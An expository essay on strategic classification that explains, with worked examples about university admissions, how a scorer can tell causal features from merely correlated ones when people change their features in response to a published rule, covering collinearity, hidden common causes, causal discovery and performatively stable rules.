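# Telling causal from non-causal features when people respond to a score

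## Scores, outcomes and the people who respond to them

Universities, lenders and insurers often judge people by a score, which is a weighted sum of recorded facts, or features, about each person. They choose the weights so that the score predicts an outcome they care about, such as success in a degree or repayment of a loan. Some features help to cause the outcome, while others are only correlated with it. A scorer can often ignore the difference if people never react to the score. But people who know the weights have a reason to change their features, and changing a feature that is only correlated with the outcome doesn't change the outcome. Computer scientists and economists have studied how a scorer can tell the two kinds of feature apart, and whether people's reactions to the score can help. Much of this work has appeared since 2019.

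*Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) describes a university whose past records show that two things predict a student's success well, school grades and the make of car the parents drive to the visit day. Suppose that doing well at school causes success at university, while the car has no effect and is only a proxy for other things that matter. The university does not know this, since the successful students in its records tend to have both good grades and expensive cars. If it puts a large weight on grades, applicants study harder and later do better. If it puts a large weight on cars, families rent expensive cars for the day, and the students do no better than they would have otherwise.

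So the university needs to observe one feature changing while the other stays the same, then wait to see whether success at university also changes. Even ten thousand more files like the ones it already has may not include such a case.

### Where the question came from

For some years, research on strategic classification, the study of how people respond to a published rule, assumed that these responses never change the outcome being predicted. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that the number of books in the parents' household correlates with a child's success at school. Parents who know that an admissions office counts books can buy them without reading any. The paper models this as a game in which a player named Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a player named Contestant changes his features at some cost.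 Jury does well when the decision matches the correct label for Contestant's original features, and Contestant cannot change that label. This assumption is roughly right for unread books but strange for school grades, and *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) notes that it rarely holds in reality.

In an early paper, *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask which grading weights would lead a student to study, which raises both test and homework marks, rather than cheat on the test or look up the homework answers online. Their teacher already knows that studying is the effort to encourage. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, and Bechavod and colleagues consider a scorer who does not know how the outcome depends on the features. Bechavod and colleagues found that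 such a scorer can, under some conditions, recover the causal features just by repeatedly refitting the rule. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, proved that designing rules that improve people's outcomes is at least as hard as working out what causes what.

More recent work sometimes assumes an answer to this question. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) does not treat the label as fixed, but it assumes that the old statistical relation between features and outcomes still holds after people have changed their features. In the university example, this would mean that a student in a rented car succeeds at the same rate as students whose parents own one. The paper defends the assumption for features that are real credentials and not mere signals. That is reasonable,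 but a university that does not know which of its features are real credentials cannot rely on the assumption.

### The model

Write x for the list of a person's features and y for the outcome. Nearly all the work on this problem uses some version of

y = β·x + noise,

where β·x means: multiply each feature by its own coefficient and add. The coefficient for a feature is the amount by which the outcome changes when that feature goes up by one unit and the others stay still. A feature is causal if its coefficient is not zero. If grades are the first feature and the car is the second, the university's world might have β = (1, 0). The noise stands for everything else that affects the outcome, and in the simplest version it averages to zero whatever a person's features are.

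Papers use different terms for these features. Bechavod and colleagues call the causal features "meaningful". *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) calls the non-causal ones "spurious" and gives a lending example similar to the car example, in which income may affect whether someone repays a loan, while education may predict repayment only because education and repayment both depend on socioeconomic status.

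The scorer publishes a rule w, another list of weights, which gives a person with features x the score w·x. The person sees w and changes the features by Δ, at a cost. The scorer then records the new features, x + Δ, and gives the score w·(x + Δ). The outcome comes later and equals β·(x + Δ) + noise, so the rule affects the outcome only through the changes people make. People want a high score and need not know or care about β. In the model of Shavit and colleagues, neither the scorer nor the people being scored know β.

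This model assumes that each feature has the same linear effect for everyone. It also assumes that people really change their features. A student who cheats in an exam raises the recorded grade without learning anything, and Bechavod and colleagues exclude such deceit from their model. The condition on the noise is also strong. Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021) drop it in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, because a student's family background can affect test scores and also affect success at college in other ways.

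### What people change

To predict Δ one needs to know what changes cost. Two simple answers dominate the literature, and they lead to rather different behaviour.

In the linear version, which Bechavod and colleagues use, each unit of change in feature k uses a fixed amount c_k of the person's total budget B. Each unit of budget spent on feature k can therefore raise the score by |w_k|/c_k. This ratio stays the same however much the person has already spent, so the best plan is to spend the whole budget on the feature with the largest ratio. That feature changes by B/c_k, increasing if its weight is positive and decreasing if it is negative, and the other features stay the same.

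Suppose the university gives grades a weight of 0.6 and cars a weight of 0.3, and that one step up takes 3 units of a family's budget for grades and 1 for cars. Each unit then adds 0.2 to the score if it goes to grades and 0.3 if it goes to cars. A family with a budget of 6 would gain 1.8 by moving six steps up in cars but only 1.2 by moving two steps up in grades, so it rents a better car even though the university weights grades twice as heavily. A student who learns easily and needs only 1.5 units per step would study instead, because each unit would add 0.4.

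The budget is necessary here because, with fixed prices and no budget, anyone who found a change worth making once would keep making it forever. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, where effort has diminishing returns, a budget and a price per unit of effort are equivalent. A pass mark can also stop people from making changes indefinitely. Under the accept-or-reject rules that Shrivastava and colleagues study, only people within reach of the cut-off change, and they do just enough to meet it. They too use the single most cost-effective feature.

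In the quadratic version each further step costs more than the last. The cost of a change is ½ΔᵀCΔ, where the matrix C records how hard each feature is to move, alone and together with the others. A person keeps going until the next bit of score is worth exactly the next bit of cost. That happens when w = CΔ, so the change is

Δ = Gw, with G = C⁻¹.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) derive the shift this way in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. Shavit and colleagues derive the same form from a model that better explains where G comes from. In it, people choose actions, and a matrix M converts each action into changes in features. For example, an insurance customer who buys a new car raises both the car's safety rating and the bill if it is wrecked. If people choose effort a to maximize their score minus ½‖a‖², the best effort is Mᵀw, and the features shift by MMᵀw. So G is MMᵀ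 when the scorer sees every feature. Its diagonal entries give how far each feature moves in response to its own weight, and its off-diagonal entries give how far a weight on one feature moves another.

If the weights are still 0.6 for grades and 0.3 for cars, and G has diagonal entries of 1 for grades and 4 for cars, with zeros elsewhere, then everyone's grades rise by 0.6 and everyone's cars by 1.2. The weights and G determine the ratio of these changes, and two people with the same costs make the same changes wherever they started. Doubling every weight doubles both changes, whereas in the linear version it has no effect because the ranking of features by score per unit of cost stays the same.

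Some people find it harder than others to change their features. Harris and colleagues let G vary between students, because an hour of study helps some more than others, and Björkegren and colleagues give each person a "gaming ability" that scales their whole response.

A field experiment by Björkegren and colleagues gives decent evidence for the general picture, if not for either formula exactly. They used a smartphone app to record how 1,557 people in Kenya used their phones, and paid them accordingly. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), the latest version of the study, describes in its appendix weekly challenges assigned at random, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text message sent in the evening. The researchers used the responses to estimate a quadratic cost for each behaviour, which was 0.035 for sending texts and 0.480 for making calls. These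 figures imply that the same payment per unit shifts texts about fourteen times as far as calls. In other weeks, they paid people whom the app classified as, for example, high earners. When they disclosed the formula, the predictive performance of standard rules fell by 23% on average.

Sending texts does not make people rich, and the authors deliberately leave aside features that cause the outcome. The experiment supports the model's account of how people respond to a rule, but it did not test whether a scorer can learn β from the response.

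### Gaming and improvement

Whether a response is gaming or improvement depends on its effect on the outcome, and defining that effect precisely requires the idea of an intervention. An intervention sets a feature to a new value from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it, and lets the consequences follow. For example, we might observe that students with expensive cars do well, but β describes what happens when we intervene by giving a student an expensive car. In Miller and colleagues' account, people who respond to a score are intervening on their own features.

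They then compare the average outcome after people respond to a rule with what it would have been had nobody responded. If the difference is positive, the rule brings about improvement; otherwise it brings about gaming. In the linear model the difference is the average of β·Δ, and with quadratic costs that are the same for everyone it is β·Gw. With β = (1, 0), the families who spent everything on cars were gaming, since their outcome did not change. The applicants with quadratic costs raised their outcome by 0.6, so by this definition they improved, even though two thirds of their movement went into cars.

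Bechavod and colleagues use a simpler test, which asks only whether the feature someone changed is causal. The two definitions agree as long as people can change each feature separately. They differ when one action changes several things, as in a toy example from Shavit and colleagues about a car insurer. Owning a car does not itself reduce accidents, but customers who buy a new one drive more defensively to protect it, so an insurer who rewards ownership gets safer drivers. A motorcycle licence does reduce accidents a little, because it helps drivers understand what motorcyclists will do. But learning to ride also makes people thrill-seeking, which increases accidents by twice as much as the licence reduces them, so rewarding the licence leads to more accidents even though the feature is causal. Predicting the effect of a rule therefore requires knowing both β and what people change to improve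 their score.

"Gaming" in this sense does not imply wrongdoing. The family with the rented car broke no rule, and Miller and colleagues point out that the approval or disapproval in these words usually reflects the point of view of whoever runs the system.

### When more data would help

The usual way to estimate β from records is least squares, which chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual outcomes. The estimate approaches β as the number of records grows, provided the records are varied enough and the noise is uncorrelated with the features.

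Now suppose that grades and cars are perfectly correlated, so that, on suitable scales, every applicant's two numbers are equal. Then the coefficients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) predict the same outcome for every applicant on file, so least squares gives no unique answer. Statisticians say that β is not identified, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions do not determine it uniquely, however large the sample.

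By contrast, suppose one applicant in a thousand has a car that their grades would not predict. An archive of a thousand files then holds about one informative case, which noise will probably obscure, but an archive of a million holds about a thousand. Here β is identified, and the university only needs more data. Bechavod and colleagues make the same point about their own method, which needs more observations the more closely features are correlated. If the correlation is perfect, no number of observations is enough.

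Hidden common causes create a different problem by biasing the estimate. If family background raises test scores and also raises college grades directly, least squares may well return a single, precise estimate of the test's effect, but that estimate will include some of the effect of family background. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias, so a scorer can't detect the problem by looking at the estimate's precision.

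A few hundred applicants with the same grades but different cars would help resolve the exact tie between grades and cars, if the cars differed for reasons unrelated to how well the applicants would do at university.

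## What the data can show when nobody responds to the score

A university that wants to know which of its features are causal will probably look first at its existing records. Suppose it collected them before anyone knew the weights, so no family had a reason to rent a car and no student had a reason to study harder to raise the score. Whether these records can separate the effect of grades from that of cars depends on how closely the two are correlated, and on whether the records omit something that affects both a feature and the outcome.

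### Features that always agree

The exact tie between grades and cars, with β = (1, 0), is an example that Bechavod and colleagues work through. Call the shared value of the two features x. A rule that puts weight a on grades and 1 − a on the car gives the score

a·x + (1 − a)·x = x,

which is also the score that the true coefficients give. Here a can be any number, so even (3, −2), which penalizes good cars, predicts as well as the truth does. Noise in the outcomes doesn't help, because all these rules make the same error on the same applicant. Testing the rules on held-out records doesn't help either, since the held-out applicants also have matching features.

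Because one column is redundant for prediction, the university might drop it. If it drops the grades, it will find a coefficient of 1 for the car. Statistical software often makes this choice automatically. *Regression with Highly Correlated Predictors* (Gregorich, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2021) describes how packages detect exact collinearity, where one feature is an exact linear combination of the others, and then omit an arbitrary variable, often the last. The order of the columns may therefore determine which feature looks causal.

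### Learning one student at a time

Some scorers adjust their weights after every new outcome, which computer scientists call online learning. One might hope that a long run of small corrections would eventually find the true coefficients. In the most common method, gradient descent, the university compares each student's outcome with the prediction and then changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that student's value of the feature:

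w₁ ← w₁ + η·error·x₁
w₂ ← w₂ + η·error·x₂

Here η is a small step size. If x₁ = x₂, both weights change by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them stays fixed while their sum settles near 1. A university that starts from (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5). One that starts from (0.8, 0) ends at (0.9, 0.1), and one that starts from (0, 0.8) ends at (0.1, 0.9), however many students it sees.

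A more sophisticated algorithm would not do better. Theorists usually judge online algorithms by their regret, which is the total prediction error minus the total error of the best fixed rule in hindsight. Every rule (a, 1 − a) has the same error on every student and therefore the same regret, so a guarantee of low regret does not imply that an algorithm will learn (1, 0). Some algorithms do pick one of the tied rules, for example by penalizing large weights, but that choice comes from the designer's preference. The rule with the smallest sum of squared weights is (0.5, 0.5) again, and penalizing large weights can also leave a university that keeps retraining its rule stuck on one feature.

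Bechavod and colleagues conclude more broadly in their introduction that, without a strategic response, online learning cannot distinguish meaningful features from non-meaningful ones when the two are correlated. This is true only if the correlation is perfect.

### Features that nearly agree

Suppose the correlation r between grades and cars is below 1, the linear model is right, and no hidden cause affects both a feature and the outcome. Least squares can then estimate the effect of grades from the part of grades that cars do not predict. When r = 0.99, cars predict about 98% of the variance in grades, and the evidence has to come from the other 2%. The variance of the estimated coefficient is approximately

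σ² / (n·s²·(1 − r²)),

where σ² is the variance of the noise, n is the number of applicants and s² is the variance of the feature. Compared with uncorrelated features, the correlation multiplies this variance by 1/(1 − r²). That factor is about 5 at r = 0.9, 50 at r = 0.99 and 500 at r = 0.999.

These penalties are large, but a scorer can make up for them with more data. If the noise and the grades both have variance 1, a hundred applicants are enough to estimate the coefficient with a standard error of 0.1 when the features are uncorrelated. At r = 0.99, the university needs about 5,000 applicants for the same standard error, and a big university may get that many in a year.

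Online learning also recovers β, but slowly. Suppose again that β = (1, 0), with variance 1 for both features, r = 0.99 and η = 0.1, and that we ignore the noise. On average, each step removes about 20% of the error in the sum of the weights but only 0.1% of the error in their difference. A university that starts from (0, 0) has weights of about (0.55, 0.45) after 100 steps and (0.98, 0.02) after 3,000. After the first 100 steps, its predictions are already nearly as good as they can be, so someone who watched only the prediction error would probably stop there and conclude that grades and cars matter about equally.

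The assumption that the model is linear matters more here than usual. Suppose that success equals grades + 0.05·grades², with no effect of the car, and that car equals grades + 0.1·grades². If grades follow a standard normal distribution, the correlation between grades and car is 0.99. Substituting for car shows that success also equals exactly 0.5·grades + 0.5·car. Least squares therefore fits the data perfectly and gives the car a coefficient of 0.5, even though it has no effect. Because the two features vary almost entirely together, a slight curve in the outcome can look like an effect of the car.

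### Hidden common causes

The bias from a hidden common cause can be as large as the whole estimate. Suppose success depends on grades and on family wealth u, which the university does not record, and that wealth also affects the car:

y = grades + u
car = u + e

Here e is a family's taste in cars. Grades, u, and e are independent, and u and e each have variance 1. The car has no effect on success. If a family rents a better one, its wealth and y stay the same.

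Least squares nevertheless gives the car a coefficient of 0.5. Because grades and cars are uncorrelated, this coefficient is the covariance between the car and the outcome divided by the variance of the car. The covariance is 1, because the car and the outcome share only u, and the variance is 2. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.51 with 10,000 applicants and from 0.499 to 0.501 with a million. More data makes the estimate more precise but does not move it toward the causal coefficient, which is 0. A check for collinearity between grades and cars would not reveal the problem either.

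The value 0.5 is correct as a prediction. Using the car halves the variance of the prediction error, so a university that only wants forecasts about people who ignore the score should use it.

Now imagine a different world in which the car really does cause success:

y = grades + 0.5·car + v

Let v have variance 0.5 and be unrelated to grades and cars. If every quantity has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the combined distribution of grades, cars and outcomes is exactly the same in both worlds. No analysis of the records can tell the worlds apart, because they produce the same records. A review of causal discovery by Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, gives the general formula. If a feature has a true effect b, and a hidden cause H affects the feature with strength λ₁ and the outcome with strength λ₂, the regression coefficient is

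b + λ₁λ₂·Var(H)/Var(feature).

A coefficient of 0.5 is therefore compatible with a true effect of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on what one assumes about H.

A hidden cause can also reverse a conclusion. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic with two treatments, where patients' ages are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In one version of the example, patients on treatment A recover if their age is below 0.4, and patients on treatment B recover only if it is below 0.3. A is better because it would cure 40% of all patients, while B would cure 30%. But the doctors give A only to patients older than 0.8, none of whom recover, and B to everyone else, of whom 37.5% recover. An analyst who has the treatments and recoveries but not the ages would conclude that A is useless and B is fairly good, and would recommend B.

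### What causal discovery can add

Besides regression, researchers can analyse such records with causal discovery, a family of methods that try to infer which variables cause which and draw the result as a graph of arrows. The classic methods test for conditional independence by checking whether two variables are still related among people who share the same value of a third.

Some patterns of this kind reveal the direction of an arrow. Suppose talent and family wealth are unrelated overall, but each helps a child get into a selective school. Among the pupils of that school, the poorer ones will tend to be more talented, because a poorer child usually needed more talent to get in. When two variables are unrelated overall but become related once we fix a third, this indicates that the third is an effect of the other two and not a cause.

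Many other patterns don't show which variable affects which. In Ni's main example, X affects Y and Y affects W, so X and W are independent among people with the same Y. The same independence holds if Y affects both X and W, or if W affects Y and Y affects X. With Gaussian noise and linear effects, all three graphs fit the data equally well, but changing X would change W only in the first graph.

Causal direction is even harder to determine with only two variables, because there is no third one to hold fixed. Miller and colleagues consider a software company that notices that its better engineers contribute more to open-source projects. Contributing may build skill, or skilled people may like to contribute, and rewarding contributions would produce better engineers only in the first case. Suppose skill and contributions are both Gaussian with variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.8. Then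 predicting either from the other gives a slope of 0.8 and leaves 36% of the variance unexplained, regardless of which one is the cause.

Researchers can orient more arrows if they assume more. One approach relies on noise that is not Gaussian. Suppose skill is either −1 or 1, with equal chances, and contributions equal skill plus luck, which is also −1 or 1. Contributions are then −2, 0 or 2. If the company predicts contributions from skill, its error is just luck, which has the same spread for everyone. If it predicts skill from contributions, the best slope is ½, and the error is zero for people at −2 or 2 but −1 or 1 for people at 0. The error now depends on the predictor, which shows that this second regression runs against the arrow. Ni explains that the method works when effects are linear, the noise is independent and non-Gaussian, and there are no hidden common causes, and that noise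 close to Gaussian provides little information in a finite sample. Another approach assumes that all the noise terms have the same variance, but changing the units of one variable can make that assumption false.

The non-Gaussian approach can also partly help with the car. Let wealth u and taste e each be −1 or 1. The least-squares error is then (u − e)/2, which is zero for the best and worst cars and −1 or 1 for those in between. The error therefore depends on the car, so the university can reject the model in which the car has an effect of 0.5 and no variable is missing. It still can't conclude that the effect is 0, because an effect of 1, together with a single hidden factor that improves the car and lowers success, would produce the same records.

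Scorers usually know the order of events, which much of this literature does not assume. For example, success at university cannot have caused an applicant's school grades. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, suggest that assuming a known time order is realistic in many studies, and that the usual practice of doing without one is contrived. I think this is right for admissions and lending, where the outcome comes years after the features. It is less clear for hiring, since an engineer's skill may have come before the contributions. Time order does not rule out a hidden common cause in either case.

 

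FCI is the best-known method that explicitly allows for hidden causes. Its output includes only the causal relations that hold in every graph compatible with the independences in the data. In the car example, grades and cars are unrelated to each other, and both are related to success. FCI would rule out success as a cause of either, which the university already knew. It would not determine whether each feature causes success or only shares a hidden cause with it. This result is correct, but the university can't use it to decide what to do about cars.

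An extra variable can sometimes settle whether grades cause success. Suppose the university also knows how far each applicant lived from school, and that a long journey lowers grades. If some hidden factor raised both grades and success, then among applicants with equal grades, those with longer journeys would tend to have more of that factor and do better at university. If journey length does not predict success among them, that is evidence that grades cause success and that no hidden factor distorts the estimate.

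The inference assumes faithfulness, which means that any independence in the data reflects the causal graph rather than effects that happen to cancel. For instance, a long journey might harm students at university by just enough to mask the hidden factor's influence. Kugler and colleagues point out that nobody can test this assumption. They also cite a proof that faithfulness alone gives no uniform guarantee, because for any sample size, effects can come close enough to cancelling that the method gets the graph wrong.

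Exact collinearity violates faithfulness and can produce odd results. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) considers the case where one variable is an exact function of another and one of the two causes an outcome. The PC algorithm, a standard method based on conditional independence, then removes the links from both variables to the outcome. With x₁ = x₂, neither grades nor the car adds information about success once we know the other, so the algorithm would find no direct link between either one and success.

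The strength of a claim to have discovered causes this way also depends on how the method was tested. Kugler and colleagues tested an algorithm called FLOP on simulated data with 50 variables. On random graphs of a common type, it recovered the arrows better than a rival method whose assumptions the data satisfied, largely because those graphs leave few arrows ambiguous. On simple chains of variables, FLOP found the links but oriented them at random, and the rival did better. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman, 2025) proves that the expected number of indistinguishable graphs grows exponentially in several realistic settings, including sparse graphs and graphs with hidden common causes. *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph* (2025) notes that resolving such ambiguities generally takes data from interventions.

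### Why the tie matters once people respond

Even if every rule (a, 1 − a) predicts equally well when nobody responds to the score, the university's choice of rule matters once families do respond. Bechavod and colleagues show this with a second example, in which the car is much easier to change than grades. Once families improve their cars by Δ₂, the rule predicts x + (1 − a)·Δ₂, while the true outcome is still x on average. The prediction is therefore too high by (1 − a)·Δ₂ unless a = 1.

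In the earlier example, a family's budget covers either two steps in grades or six in cars, which shows how much this can matter.

| Published rule (grades, car) | What families change | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | grades, up 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | grades, up 2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | cars, up 6 | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | cars, up 6 | 6 | 0 |
| (2, −1) | cars, down 6 | 6 | 0 |

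All five rules had identical errors on the old records. The rule (0.8, 0.2) leads families to study, although it underestimates the benefit of studying. The rule (0.5, 0.5), which gradient descent reaches when started from zero, leads them to spend everything on cars. The rule (2, −1) would lead them to put effort into arriving in a worse car.

Hidden wealth causes the same problem even when the features aren't tied to each other. The best predictor in that example gave grades a weight of 1 and cars a weight of 0.5. A family's budget raises the score by 2 if spent on grades and by 3 if spent on cars, so families spend it on cars and improve them by six steps. The university expects a gain of 3, but the actual outcome doesn't change.

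### Checking a set of records

To check for exact collinearity, a scorer can make a table with one row for each person and one column for each feature, subtract each column's average, and compute the table's rank. The rank is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a linear combination of the others. If the rank is smaller than the number of features, the records cannot identify all the coefficients.

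Correlations between pairs of features can miss that one feature is fully determined by several others. Gregorich and colleagues give the example of a blood test that reports five types of white blood cell and their total. Every pairwise correlation is below 1, yet the total is exactly the sum of the other five. The same problem arises when a university records marks in five subjects and their total.

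Rank gives only a yes-or-no answer, and rounding can make that answer misleading. If the university rounds the total, the rank may be full even though the only separate information in the total is rounding error. The eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix are more informative because each one measures how much people vary along one combination of features. If grades and cars each have variance 1 and their correlation is r, the eigenvalues are 1 + r for the direction in which both rise together and 1 − r for the direction in which one rises as the other falls. The variance of an estimate along such a direction is σ²/(nλ), where λ is the eigenvalue. If the smallest eigenvalue is 0.01, the university needs a hundred times as many records as it would with an eigenvalue of 1 to reach the same precision. If it is zero, no number of records is enough. The direction with the smallest eigenvalue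 shows which features the records fail to separate. Because units affect eigenvalues, the university should first put all the features on a common scale.

Rules of thumb for how much collinearity is too much can conflict. One treats a variance inflation factor above 10 as a problem. This factor is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variance that the other features predict. Another rule uses the condition number, the square root of the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, and treats values above 100 as a sign of collinearity. Gregorich and colleagues report both measures for two pairs of variables. For total white blood cells and neutrophils, one of the five types of white blood cell, the inflation factor is 28 and the condition number is 23. For annual carbon emissions and the calendar year, they are 7 and 303. The two measures rank the pairs in opposite order, probably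 because calendar years are all far from zero and so are hard to separate from the model's constant term. A safer check is whether each coefficient's standard error is small compared with an effect that would change the decision.

There is no comparable calculation for hidden common causes, so the university has to rely on what it knows about its applicants. It can list things that might affect both a feature and the outcome, such as family wealth, parents' education, school quality and the student's health. For each item, the university should ask whether it plausibly changes the feature and whether it could also change success by some other route. Family wealth belongs on the list because it makes the car affordable and also means students don't need a job during their degree. A taste for expensive cars probably has no such second route to success, so it can be left out. The university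 can then add any listed items it can record to the regression.

An analyst can calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the estimate. *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022) reviews a formula in which the bias depends on how much of the remaining variation the hidden cause explains in the feature and how much it explains in the outcome. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes the robustness value, a single number for how strong a hidden cause would need to be to cancel the estimate if it were equally related to the feature and the outcome.

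In the car example the robustness value is about 0.62, so a hidden cause that explained equal shares of the remaining variation in the car and in success would have to explain about 62% of each to cancel the estimate. Wealth explains only 50% of the variation in cars, but it still cancels the estimate because it explains all of the remaining variation in success. The university should therefore consider the two shares separately.

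Choosing plausible values for them is the hard part. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) proposes comparing the hidden cause with a recorded feature, for example by arguing that the hidden cause is no stronger than the most important recorded feature. This comparison can also mislead. In the car example, the only other feature is grades, which are unrelated to cars, so a hidden cause "as strong as grades" would produce no bias. If the university cannot record wealth or put a credible limit on its influence, it may still be able to use changes in its own rule as an instrument, meaning a source of variation in cars that is unrelated to wealth.

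## What a single fixed score can show when people respond

Suppose the university now publishes a rule and leaves it in force for years. Applicants learn the weights and change their features, and a few years later the university sees how they did. Unlike the old records, the new ones show outcomes after applicants have changed their features. How much the university learns from them depends mostly on whether different applicants change different features.

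### When everyone makes the same change

When everyone has the same quadratic costs, every applicant's features move by the same vector Gw. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its algorithms, which simulate the response to a rule by adding one vector to everyone's features and one number to everyone's outcome.

The average of the features therefore moves by Gw, the same amount as each person's features. Their covariance matrix stays the same because it depends only on how people differ from the average. If grades and cars were equal for every applicant before the rule, they now differ by the same amount for every applicant, so they are still perfectly collinear. Every outcome also changes by the same amount, β·Gw, so the covariances between features and outcomes stay the same. Least-squares slopes depend only on these covariances,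 so refitting the model gives the same slopes as before, or the same set of equally well-fitting slopes if the features are collinear.

The only thing that can change is the constant term. Suppose that slopes b and a constant a fitted the records from before the rule. After the response, the same slopes fit with the constant

a + (β − b)·Gw.

A university can learn about β from the response only by comparing the new constant with the old one, so it learns nothing from the response if it doesn't know the old constant.

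For example, let β = (1, 0) and let G be the identity matrix, so each feature moves by its own weight. If the university publishes (0, 1), every family improves its car by one step and nobody's success changes. An applicant who started at (x, x) now has features (x, x + 1) and an average outcome of x, so the rule's prediction is too high by 1 for everyone. The university can correct this by subtracting 1 from every score and keeping all the weight on cars. Putting all the weight on grades and subtracting nothing would work equally well. Without earlier outcomes, the university can't tell whether improving the car had no effect, or whether it helped and these applicants would have done worse than earlier ones without the better car.

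Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, get a similar result in a model where changing the feature never affects what the scorer wants to know. Each person has a natural level of the feature, which the scorer wants to recover, and raises the feature above that level by an amount proportional to the rule's weight and to the person's gaming ability. If everyone has the same gaming ability, the refitted slope is 1 and the constant falls by exactly the amount of gaming. The refitted predictions are then perfect, even though all the change in the feature was gaming. A scorer should therefore not treat good accuracy after a refit as evidence that people have improved.

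Outcomes from before the rule can resolve the ambiguity. In the example with (0, 1), suppose the university knows that the constant used to be 0, and old records show that the two coefficients add up to 1. Cars rose by one step and success did not change, so the coefficient of the car is 0 and the coefficient of grades is 1. These baseline data are in effect data from a different rule that gives every feature a weight of zero.

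The inference assumes that nothing else changed. If the university had also made its courses easier, and this had raised everyone's success by 0.5, the same calculation would give coefficients of (0.5, 0.5). Old records without outcomes are not enough when the constant term is unknown, because they show how far the features moved but not how applicants would have done if the features had stayed the same. Bechavod and colleagues suggest using such records to estimate the average features, but their model has no constant term to estimate.

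The constant also matters for a method that Shavit and colleagues propose for estimating β when the scorer sees every feature. They first estimate how features respond, then choose the rule w that maximizes the smallest eigenvalue of E[(x + Gw)(x + Gw)ᵀ] and run least squares on the people who face that rule. Unlike the covariance matrix, this matrix is computed without subtracting the mean, so a common shift affects it. If the shared value of grades and cars has mean 0 and variance 1, and G is the identity, the smallest eigenvalue is 0 with no rule and about 0.38 under the rule (1, 0).

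That improvement depends on knowing the constant. It disappears if least squares has to estimate the constant too, because grades now exceed cars by exactly 1 for everyone, so the difference between the two columns is just another constant. The procedure begins with a round in which the scorer discloses no rule, and a scorer who records outcomes as well as features in that round will have the baseline.

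### A rule that is accurate but uninformative

Even baseline data can fail to help. Suppose, as before, that β = (1, 0), grades and cars are equal, and G is the identity, and that the university publishes the rule (0.5, 0.5). A university could easily end up with this rule, because gradient descent reaches it when it starts from zero.

Every applicant raises both features by 0.5. The score rises by

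0.5·0.5 + 0.5·0.5 = 0.5,

and the outcome rises by

1·0.5 + 0·0.5 = 0.5.

The rule was accurate on the old records and is still accurate now that people have responded to it. Each applicant has moved from (x, x) to (x + 0.5, x + 0.5), so the two features are still equal in every record. Every pair of coefficients that adds up to 1 therefore fits the old records, the new records and the change between them. Someone who believed that only cars mattered would find no evidence against that belief, because cars and success both rose by 0.5.

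The applicants put half of their total effort into cars, which does them no good. Under the rule (1, 0), they would raise their grades by a full step, and success would rise by 1 instead of 0.5. The university cannot see this in its data.

Theorists would call (0.5, 0.5) performatively stable, meaning it is a best fit to the data people generate in response to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a test for stability. The scorer collects data under the current rule, fits the best rule to those data, and checks whether the current rule fits them at least as well. The university's rule would pass every year. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable rules to echo chambers, and point out that data from one rule generally don't show how well any other rule would do once people had responded to it.

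Even if only one rule is stable, a university that finds it may not have found the causal coefficients. Avasarala and colleagues prove, for a model with the same kind of response, that retraining converges to a stable rule when responses are weak enough. But their proof assumes that the prediction error is strongly convex in the weights, which implies that any dataset has a single best fit. Exactly tied features violate this assumption. In their experiments, they add a penalty on large weights, which restores a single best fit but favours equal weights for two features that always move together, whatever the true coefficients are.

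Among rules of the form (a, 1 − a), only (0.5, 0.5) and the true coefficients, (1, 0), remain accurate without any adjustment. The predicted gain is a² + (1 − a)² and the actual gain is a, and these are equal only when a = ½ or a = 1. Under every rule except (0.5, 0.5), grades and cars move by different amounts, so a university with comparable baseline outcomes could work out both coefficients, as it did with (0, 1). For this purpose, a rule that makes visible mistakes is more useful to the university than (0.5, 0.5).

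The uninformative rule depends on the costs of changing each feature. Suppose cars are four times as responsive as grades, so G has diagonal entries of 1 and 4. The rule (0.8, 0.2) then moves grades by 0.8 and cars by 4·0.2 = 0.8. The prediction and the outcome both rise by 0.8, and the features again stay tied. For any quadratic costs that everyone shares, some rule with weights adding up to 1 has this property, because the scorer can always find weights that move both features equally. A university using the rule (0.8, 0.2) might even look careful, because the rule gives a low weight to cars, which are easy to change.

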